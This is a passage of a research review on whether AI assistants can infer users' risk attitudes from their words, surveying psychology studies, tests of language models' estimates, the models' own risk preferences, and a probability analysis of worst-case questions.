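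Risk-averse people wrote less and were more likely to give a minimal answer or none. Among respondents who mentioned an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and 2% described one they had avoided. Arslan and colleagues suggest that avoided risks are harder to remember. Someone who took a taxi home instead of walking at night, for example, has no incident to recall. If chatbot users also mention mainly the risks they take, an assistant will have less evidence about cautious users and would be wrong to treat their silence as a sign of an average attitude.

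The researchers had asked all these people to think about risk, and each person's first answer explained a number they had just chosen. Most chatbot users have no such reason to mention risk. Peters and colleagues found that personality was much harder to infer when a chatbot was only helping people than when it was assessing them. Risk attitudes could be harder to infer too, although a long conversation gives far more text to work from than ten words.

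The everyday risks in the answers also differed from laboratory ones. Respondents mentioned investments 771 times and relationships 760 times, but gambling only 119 times. One elderly respondent listed getting into the bathtub as a risk. The readers were still equally accurate for old and young respondents, apparently because they judged each risk by what it meant for the person taking it.

### Words that people associate with risk

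Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, asked 1,205 Germans for the first five words that "risk" brought to mind, and then for five associations with each of those words. They used the second set to sort the first into five groups: Threat (such as "danger" and "fear"), Fortune (such as "money" and "fun"), Activity (such as "car" and "smoking"), Investment (such as "shares") and Analysis (such as "ponder" and "decision"). "Danger" was by far the most common answer, given by 43% of participants.

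Participants also rated their willingness to take risks in general and in six areas of life. People whose words were closer to Fortune or Analysis mostly gave higher ratings, and people whose words were closer to Threat or Activity mostly gave lower ones. The pattern was much the same in every area, which fits the idea that self-ratings share a general component.

The five groups explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the ratings, a correlation of about 0.16. Adding age and gender raised this to 4.8%. Wulff and Mata also tried a general language tool that represents each word by 300 numbers. It explained 1.9% by itself, and adding it to the other predictors lowered the variation explained from 4.8% to 4.3%. The more detailed representation of the words therefore did not help, at least with only five words per person.

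Some of the associations are the opposite of what one might expect. Analysis words were associated with more willingness to take risks, so a user who asks an assistant to weigh up a decision carefully is not necessarily cautious. "Courage" was also associated with more willingness, although it was one of the common words in the Threat group. "Extreme sports" was associated with less willingness, perhaps because people who think of skydiving as the typical risk don't do it themselves. Arslan's readers, by contrast, saw what people had actually done.

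The words people associate with risk also differ by language. In existing collections of word associations, Threat words made up 49% of the responses to "risk" in Dutch and 30% in English. A model that counted such words without allowing for this difference could judge Dutch speakers to be more cautious than they are.

The link between Threat words and lower ratings comes closest of these results to supporting the idea that frequent questions about worst cases reveal risk aversion. But it involves only the associations people give when a researcher presents the word "risk", and it is weak even there.

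### Reasons for particular decisions

Researchers can learn little from ratings and word associations about how people reach a decision. Rolison asked 202 Americans to judge the benefits and risks of 12 activities and how likely they were to do them, and then to describe how they had made those judgments. In follow-up studies, participants chose from a list of the methods described in the first study, including intuition, imagination and feeling.

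People who said they had weighed risks against rewards tended to enjoy analytical thinking, and their willingness to take a risk depended more closely on their own ratings of its risk and benefit. The decision methods people reported were also stable over time. Written explanations can therefore contain lasting information about how someone decides. This is different from how much risk they will accept, since a user who lists pros and cons may be bold or cautious.

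In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people make 20 choices between lotteries with real money at stake and explain each choice in their own words. One choice was between a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000. The median explanation was 27 words long.

The researchers defined 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome or the higher maximum. Each reason had a description in words and a formal rule that determined which lottery it favoured. Alibaba's Qwen3 model then judged how likely each explanation was to contain each reason. In 95% of cases, most of the identified reasons favoured the lottery the person had chosen.

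This shows that a model can extract reasons from ordinary language, but not that it can predict behaviour, because people wrote the explanations after choosing and an explanation usually gives the choice away. In a harder test, Fuławka and colleagues used the reasons in 80% of the data to predict the choices in the remaining 20%, for which the model had no explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

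| Reasons used for the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reasons that all participants gave across all problems | 65.1 |
| Reasons that this person gave for other problems | 65.1 |
| Reasons that participants gave for this problem | 76.3 |
| Reasons that similar participants gave for this problem | 76.8 |

Knowing which reasons a person usually gave helped no more than knowing which reasons people give on average. Knowing the problem added 11 percentage points, and then considering what kind of person was choosing added only half a point. In a separate analysis, the variance in reasons was also much larger between problems (3.58) than between people (0.32).

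The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the problem. Sixteen of the 20 problems came from research on prospect theory, an account of risky choice, and psychologists designed them to bring out contrasting choices. Each person's profile also rested on only about 16 choices, and would not fully capture how people who give the same reasons differ in the weight they attach to them.

Most participants mentioned avoiding losses at some point, because many of the problems gave them a reason to. To infer a trait from someone's explanation of a decision, an assistant would therefore have to know how other people explain the same decision.

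### Risk attitudes in everyday writing

Explanations and word associations come from people who know that the subject is risk, while social media posts are closer to ordinary conversation. In 2018, the Emory University psychologists Robert Thorstad and Phillip Wolff published a study of tweets by more than 38,000 people, according to The Emory Wheel, the university's newspaper. They measured how far ahead people thought and compared this with the decisions those people made.

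According to an account published by the Association of American Universities, some of the participants also played the balloon game. Those whose tweets referred to the more distant future were less likely to risk fully inflating the balloon. The researchers also analysed about eight million tweets from users whose profiles linked them to a particular state. Risky behaviour was more common in states whose tweets referred to the nearer future, judging by statistics on seat belts, drunken driving and teenage pregnancy.

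The individual result is more relevant because the participants wrote their tweets for their own purposes. But looking ahead is not the same as disliking risk, and the balloon game belongs to the least reliable class of measures. The comparison of states cannot establish anything about individuals. States also differ in income, age and many other ways that could affect both what people tweet about and how they drive.

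Hedging with words such as "might" and "possibly" could plausibly reflect a writer's caution, but *Not When But Whether*, a study of how people talk about the future, found that it depends strongly on language and situation. When the researchers described events as uncertain, English speakers used significantly more low-certainty language than Dutch speakers. English speakers, unlike Dutch speakers, also hedged more about events further in the future, at least when the researchers had not presented those events as certain.

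A user who writes "the flight might be late" may therefore be hedging only because the flight's timing is uncertain and they are writing in English. To treat hedges as evidence of a risk attitude, researchers would have to compare people who write in the same language about equally uncertain events. Hedging also expresses how likely a person thinks something is, while a risk attitude concerns what they would do given that likelihood, so someone can be very unsure about an investment and still buy it.

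### What the 2024 paper overlooked

Several studies of how risk attitudes appear in natural language had been published by October 2024, when Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote that they knew of none. The study of tweets appeared in 2018, followed by Arslan and colleagues in 2020, Wulff and Mata in 2022, and Rolison in 2023. Arslan and colleagues used the same general question that Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend. One of Arslan's co-authors was Thomas Dohmen, whose earlier survey Clatterbuck and colleagues cite in support of that question.

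This research makes the original suggestion more plausible in one respect, because even ten words about risk contain some information about the writer's attitude. It also gives reasons for caution that were not yet available when the 2024 paper was written. The correlations are low, risk-averse people write less, some intuitive clues are misleading, and the reasons people give depend heavily on the decision they face.

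These studies did not test whether people who often ask an assistant about worst-case scenarios are more risk averse than others. Their participants answered questions, listed words, explained choices or posted tweets, but did not ask an assistant for help.

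## Tests of language models on people's risk attitudes

Researchers have begun to test how well language models estimate people's risk attitudes. The tests differ mainly in what the model receives: a person's own words, a written profile, a few demographic facts, an answer to a risk question or a record of past choices. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that gives a model someone's ordinary conversations with an assistant and checks its estimate against that person's measured risk attitude.

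### Estimates from people's own words

*Text2Decision*, an early attempt from 2023, used think-aloud reports, in which people say what they are thinking while they choose between gambles. The researchers trained a model on the questions from a large collection of decision tasks, without any think-aloud reports, and then applied it to reports from people and from GPT-4. It detected the decision styles the researchers assigned to GPT-4 and some rules of thumb that people used. But people thinking aloud about a gamble talk about little except risk, so this task is much easier than inferring risk attitudes from an ordinary chat.

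Xing (2024), in *Financial risk tolerance profiling from text*, tried to infer people's financial risk tolerance from what they write online. No existing dataset paired texts with their writers' risk tolerance, so Xing computed it from the writers' Big Five personality scores, using a formula that combined three earlier regression studies. A small neural network trained on these labels assigned about 51% of writers to the correct class out of four, compared with about 34% for language models not trained on the task.

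The study therefore did not measure anyone's risk tolerance. Its labels reflect only the part of risk tolerance that personality scores can predict. If the five traits explain 10% of the variation in people's risk tolerance, a model that reproduced Xing's labels perfectly would correlate with real risk tolerance at √0.10, or about 0.32, and the network was far from perfect. The result is better evidence about inferring personality than about inferring risk attitudes.

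*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the closest test so far. Ellis and Huang asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions telling an AI agent their preferences, and then choose from 13 new pairs. The participants had a reason to write clear instructions because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's new choices from different kinds of information.

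| What the prediction used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own written description | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Claude predicted 65% of choices correctly without knowing anything about the people, because people choose so similarly. Their own descriptions raised this by only six percentage points, to 71%. Predictions from the descriptions were 95% correct in the easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, and 66% correct in the hard pairs, compared with 50% for coin flips. No method could reach 100%, because people do not always repeat their own choices. Without knowing how often people repeat them, one can't say how much of the possible improvement the descriptions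 achieved.

What people write seems to limit how accurate the predictions are. Claude's descriptions of the same people averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and predictions from Claude's descriptions were almost as accurate as those from the choices themselves. People also had little idea which kind of information would serve them better. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. People wrote their descriptions just after making 13 choices between lotteries and could look back at those choices while writing. An assistant would rarely find anything as direct in ordinary requests.

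More text about a person does not necessarily help a model predict their choices. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports a study in which a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 predicted their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer would have been right 40.7% of the time. Yet the transcripts raised the share of people whose Myers–Briggs personality type was among GPT-5's two guesses from 33% to 54%. The dilemmas were about values, not gambles, but a model might similarly infer someone's character reasonably well and still fail to predict their choices about risk.

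In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), language models questioned investors to elicit their preferences and matched or nearly matched a human expert's accuracy for two of three investor profiles. Accuracy for the risk-taking profile was 40.5% lower and close to random, partly because the models invented preferences and partly because the investors misunderstood things. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a benchmark for financial recommendations, includes conversations that express preferences indirectly. But its designers generated each opening dialogue from the person's questionnaire answers, so the dialogues were built to contain the information a model has to infer.

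### Estimates from profiles and demographics

Other researchers give the model a description of a person and ask what that person would do. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used 400 invented people, half men and half women. An Alibaba model wrote the profiles by describing people who might ask particular financial questions. For each profile, two small open models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, then classified the person's attitude to risk, decided how much of $10 the person would put into shares instead of government bonds, and chose between gambles and sure amounts as that person.

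Liu and colleagues used the gambles to estimate the parameters of prospect theory, including α, which describes how the value a person places on a gain grows with its size (gain^α). People with an α below 1 are more cautious about gains, and those with an α above 1 are bolder.

| Model and gender of the profile | Classified as risk averse | Invested in shares | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, men | 24.5% | $6.33 | 1.218 |
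| Llama 3, women | 94.5% | $5.11 | 1.219 |
| OLMo 2, men | 16.0% | $7.13 | 1.005 |
| OLMo 2, women | 90.0% | $6.50 | 1.005 |

Even when a model's label for a person's risk attitude looks correct, it is a poor guide to how the model will act for that person. The models treated men and women very differently when labeling them, somewhat differently when investing for them, and the same when choosing between gambles for them. Llama labeled nearly all the women risk averse but chose gambles for them as if they enjoyed risk. It also gave losses only about half as much weight as gains, whereas prospect theory holds that people give losses more weight.

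The label may also be wrong. The 400 people don't exist, so Liu and colleagues could only check whether the answers fitted known differences between groups. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, Llama's percentages imply that the averages for men and women are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, which is implausibly large for a psychological trait. Researchers disagree about whether women are more risk averse on average. The profiles themselves may also have contained stereotypes, since the one the paper prints describes a young male engineer interested in day trading.

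Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of their paper that further training improved the parameters related to losses. In the preprint, the labels for that training came from asking a language model the same classification question. Training on such labels can make a model's choices match them, but it can't correct any labels that were stereotypes.

Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, asked commercial and open models to score the risk appetite of investor profiles built to resemble those of real users. They then changed details that should not affect the score, such as country and gender. The scores changed, and GPT-4o gave higher ones to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. Some models came close to the expected scores for people with low or medium risk appetite, but none stayed consistent across countries and groups.

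Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared models' choices with those real people made in lottery experiments from four cities. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, then had the models choose between the same lotteries in that person's place. The table gives the average risk aversion estimated from the choices, where 0 means risk-neutral and higher numbers mean more cautious.

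| City | Participants | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

These differences are large when converted into money. One of the Hong Kong lotteries was a coin flip between 50 and 2,000, worth 1,025 on average. Someone with the participants' average risk aversion would exchange it for a guaranteed payment of at least 466. The minimum would be 131 with GPT-4o's value and 663 with o1-mini's.

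GPT-4o overstated people's risk aversion in all four cities. Song and colleagues conclude that both models do this, but o1-mini understated it in Hong Kong, which supplied three-quarters of the participants. Writing the prompt in Chinese made the estimates for Hong Kong and Nanjing worse, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' own language. In Nanjing, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.357 to 0.951.

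All these figures are averages, so a model could match a city's average exactly and still be unable to distinguish its cautious residents from its bold ones. Age, gender, education and income would do little to help the model tell them apart, especially in Dhaka, where all the participants were men and most were taxi drivers.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people and language models in a game about racing to develop AI. The human players first chose among gambles for real money, which measured their caution. The most and least cautious groups then differed by only about five percentage points in how often they made the unsafe move, a difference that could be due to chance. Models given a persona explicitly described as cautious or bold mostly played accordingly. They followed the persona like an instruction, so a model playing a "risk averse" persona may be a poor guide to how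 a risk-averse person behaves.

### Stated answers and past choices

*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that when given a client's self-reported risk tolerance, models base their investment advice mainly on it and give too little weight to age, income and how soon the client will need the money. Financial rules require advisers to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses.

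Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested how unreliable survey answers about risk affect the investment advice that models give. An American survey had asked the same households about their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers the second time. The researchers gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer. Among households whose answers differed, the share of savings that the models recommended investing in stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

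Some of that movement is reasonable, since people's attitudes do change, and these two years included a financial crisis. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues calculated the weight that an adviser should give to the answer over what the client's other details already predict:

weight = (reliability − share predicted) / (1 − share predicted)

The correlation between the two answers, 0.47, served as the measure of reliability, and the other details predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The weight on the client's answer is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.33. If a client's details suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and the client chooses level 1, the best estimate is about 1.67. Most of the models responded to the answer as strongly as they did when the prompt described it as very reliable. Weighting it correctly would have made their advice two to three times as stable.

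Warning the models that the answer was noisy made some of them give more stable advice, but they also relied more on the client's age and moved cautious clients toward a standard portfolio. They told clients who had said they would take no risk at all to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Asking one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test. When the client corrected a mistaken answer, the change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and when the client confirmed a real change, the models still adjusted their advice.

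Risk attitudes inferred from conversation would need at least as much caution as these questionnaire answers. A model that overreacts to an explicit answer may also overreact to its own guess, and the user would have no questionnaire answers to correct.

Past choices can also reveal a person's risk attitude. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024), the researchers gave GPT-4 between 1 and 175 of a customer's earlier choices and had it recommend how to divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with even odds. They simulated most of the earlier choices from preferences estimated from real people.

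They distinguished two reasons for caution. One is a curved utility function, like that of Buchak's Alice, who has little use for more than $50. The other is disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome, much as her Bob does. In an even gamble, the better outcome gets a weight of 1 / (2 + β), where β measures disappointment aversion. The people's average β was 0.275, which lowers that weight from 50% to 44%.

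Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4's recommendations were unrelated to a customer's risk aversion when it had seen only one of the customer's choices. With ten or more choices, the recommendations followed risk aversion, and did so more closely as the number grew. But they barely followed disappointment aversion, even after 175 choices. The same difference appeared when the researchers used 25 real choices from each of 323 people. GPT-4 is now an old model, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 used 13 choices about as well as a standard economic model did. Still, the GPT-4 results show how an assistant could learn that a user is cautious without learning what kind of caution it is.

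### The model's own attitude to risk

A model that knows little about a user has to start from some default. The best one is the average attitude of people like that user, but a model might use its own attitude instead. A simple way to describe the result is:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × default

Here w is the weight of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose a coin flip pays $20 or nothing, which is worth $10 on average, and the smallest certain payment accepted in its place is $8 for the average person, $7 for a particular user and $9.50 for the model itself. If the evidence correctly points to $7 but deserves a weight of only 0.3, a model estimates $7.70 when it starts from the human average and $8.75 when it starts from its own attitude. With a weight of 0.9, the estimates would be $7.10 and $7.25. The distortion would therefore matter most where the evidence is weak, as it usually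 is in conversation.

Models have measurable attitudes to risk, although the results depend on the method. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. All twelve were risk averse, but to very different degrees. The researchers estimate that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would exchange an investment with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation for one with a 30% standard deviation if the return rose to 11.7%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 would require 18.4%.

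A model's attitude can also carry over from one kind of decision to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They separated how dangerous each participant judged a situation to be from what the participant then did. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, so if models projected their own attitudes onto users, they would misjudge very cautious and very bold users most.

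*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the distortion itself. It is also a Rethink Priorities study, with Clatterbuck as a co-author. Nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average, either for themselves or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. The table gives the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. A risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 because the sure amounts rose in steps. Lower scores mean more caution.

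| Model | For itself | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Five models chose more cautiously for a human than for themselves, so they did not simply apply their own risk attitude to the person. Compared with Opus, Kimi was less cautious for itself and slightly more cautious for a person. The other four (DeepSeek, Sonnet, GPT-5.6 and Qwen) made no meaningful distinction and were close to risk-neutral for both. Since most people are somewhat risk averse, these four probably take too much risk by default when they have no information about a user. They may also have treated maximising the average payout as the best way to serve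 someone, whatever that person would have chosen.

Most of these models appear less cautious than the ones Buchanan and Foster tested. Many of those were older, and answering with one letter leaves no room to calculate. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier GPT models were more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning, and that newer ones are close to risk-neutral, apparently because they calculate the average payout. Some of the newest models still grew more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 5's risk premium was about 5% for gambles worth $10 and about 15% for those worth $10 million. If a model's default risk attitude affects its estimates of users, the effect may therefore differ between low-stakes questions, such as what to have for lunch, and high-stakes ones, such as whether to buy a house.

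None of these studies measures how much a model's own risk attitude distorts its estimates of users' attitudes, because none varies the model's attitude while keeping the users and the evidence about them the same. Such an experiment is feasible, since Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 to be either nearly risk-neutral or clearly risk averse, and a study could have both kinds of copy estimate the same people's attitudes from the same text.

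The indirect evidence on whether a model's own risk attitude biases its judgments of people is mixed. With no information about a customer, GPT-4's recommendations in the study by Kim and colleagues had an average β of −0.045, meaning it gave slightly more weight to the better outcome. After it saw customers' choices, its average rose to 0.038, still far below the human average of 0.275. A bias toward the model's own attitude would produce that pattern. Such a bias could also explain why GPT-4o exaggerated people's caution in the four cities, because Buchanan and Foster found that GPT-4o is itself risk averse. But *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), which had models fill in investor questionnaires, describes GPT as moderately aggressive and Llama as more conservative. By that measure, GPT's errors about people would be in the opposite direction to its own attitude.

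### What a question about the worst case reveals

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested that an agent could infer risk aversion from frequent questions about worst-case scenarios. Nobody appears to have measured how much more often risk-averse people ask such questions, so the percentages here are assumptions. If half of all users are risk averse, and 40% of them and 20% of the others ask about the worst case when they face a decision, one such question raises the probability that the user is risk averse from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. The table shows how this probability changes with the circumstances.

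| Circumstances | Risk-averse users who ask | Others who ask | Probability that the asker is risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Three questions, independent decisions | 6.4% | 0.8% | 89% |
| Three questions, same decision | 32.4% | 16.2% | 67% |
| One question, high stakes | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| One question, stakes unclear | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| One question, some users ask for work | 46% | 28% | 62% |
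| Three questions, some users ask for work | 15.8% | 10.7% | 60% |
| One question about skydiving | 6% | 16% | 27% |

Three questions raise the probability to 89% if each is independent evidence, as it might be if a user asks about a flight in March, a lease in June and a phone contract in October. But if all three questions are about the same used car, and 90% of people who ask one such question go on to ask another whatever their attitude to risk, the second and third add no evidence. An assistant that counted messages instead of the decisions they concern would therefore be far too confident.

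When the stakes are high, a question about risks can provide no evidence of the user's risk attitude. Before an operation, perhaps 80% of each group would ask what could go wrong, so the probability would stay at 50%. If the stakes are high in half of all cases and the assistant can't tell which, a question raises the probability only to 55%.

Even a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average outcomes, needs to know about bad ones. Suppose a non-refundable ticket costs $300 and a refundable one costs $360. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above one in six, so a risk-neutral traveller has reason to ask what happens if they have to cancel. Asking is informative about a traveller's risk attitude only if risk-averse travellers ask more often than this calculation requires.

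Xing's review of earlier research includes a study in which anxious people tended to save money and avoid investing, and expected high risks and low returns. An assistant that mistook an anxious user for a risk-averse one might predict their investments correctly, but for the wrong reason. Accurate odds could change the mind of a user who overestimates the danger, but someone who dislikes risk might still decline to invest. The anxiety may also be temporary.

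Some people ask about bad outcomes because not knowing distresses them, which psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. They might ask as many questions about good outcomes, and once they know the odds, they may accept a gamble that others would refuse. To tell this apart from risk aversion, an assistant would have to compare a user's questions about bad outcomes with their questions in general.

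Answers can also provoke further questions. Someone who searches the web for the cause of a headache and reads about brain tumours has a new reason to search, whatever their attitude to risk. Similarly, if a cautious model lists several dangers the user had not considered, the user may ask about each of them, and the model may mistake these questions for a sign that the user is cautious. The model's own attitude would then have influenced the evidence as well as the default.

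Many people ask about worst cases for work. Suppose that 10% of users are insurers, lawyers, safety engineers and other professionals who always ask, and that they are equally common in both groups. One question then raises the probability of risk aversion to 62% instead of 67%. Three questions about independent decisions raise it to only 60%, because people who ask that often are mostly doing their jobs. Under these assumptions, the frequent questions that Clatterbuck and colleagues had in mind would indicate someone's occupation better than their attitude to risk.

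Some users ask questions on someone else's behalf. A man who rides a motorcycle may want to know everything that could go wrong with his mother's hip replacement. Mikaelson and colleagues cite research showing that people are often, though not always, more cautious when they decide for others than for themselves. An assistant could therefore correctly judge how cautious his questions are and still be wrong about his attitude to his own risks.

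Some users ask about the worst case to prepare for a risk they mean to take. Suppose that half of people are risk averse, and that 10% of them and 40% of the others ever consider skydiving. Among those who do, 60% of the risk-averse and 40% of the others ask about the worst case. Then 6% of all risk-averse people and 16% of everyone else ask, so the probability that someone who asks is risk averse is 27%. Risk-averse people who consider skydiving are more likely to ask, but far fewer of them consider it. A model that inferred risk aversion from the worried question, without taking into account that it was about skydiving, would probably be wrong.
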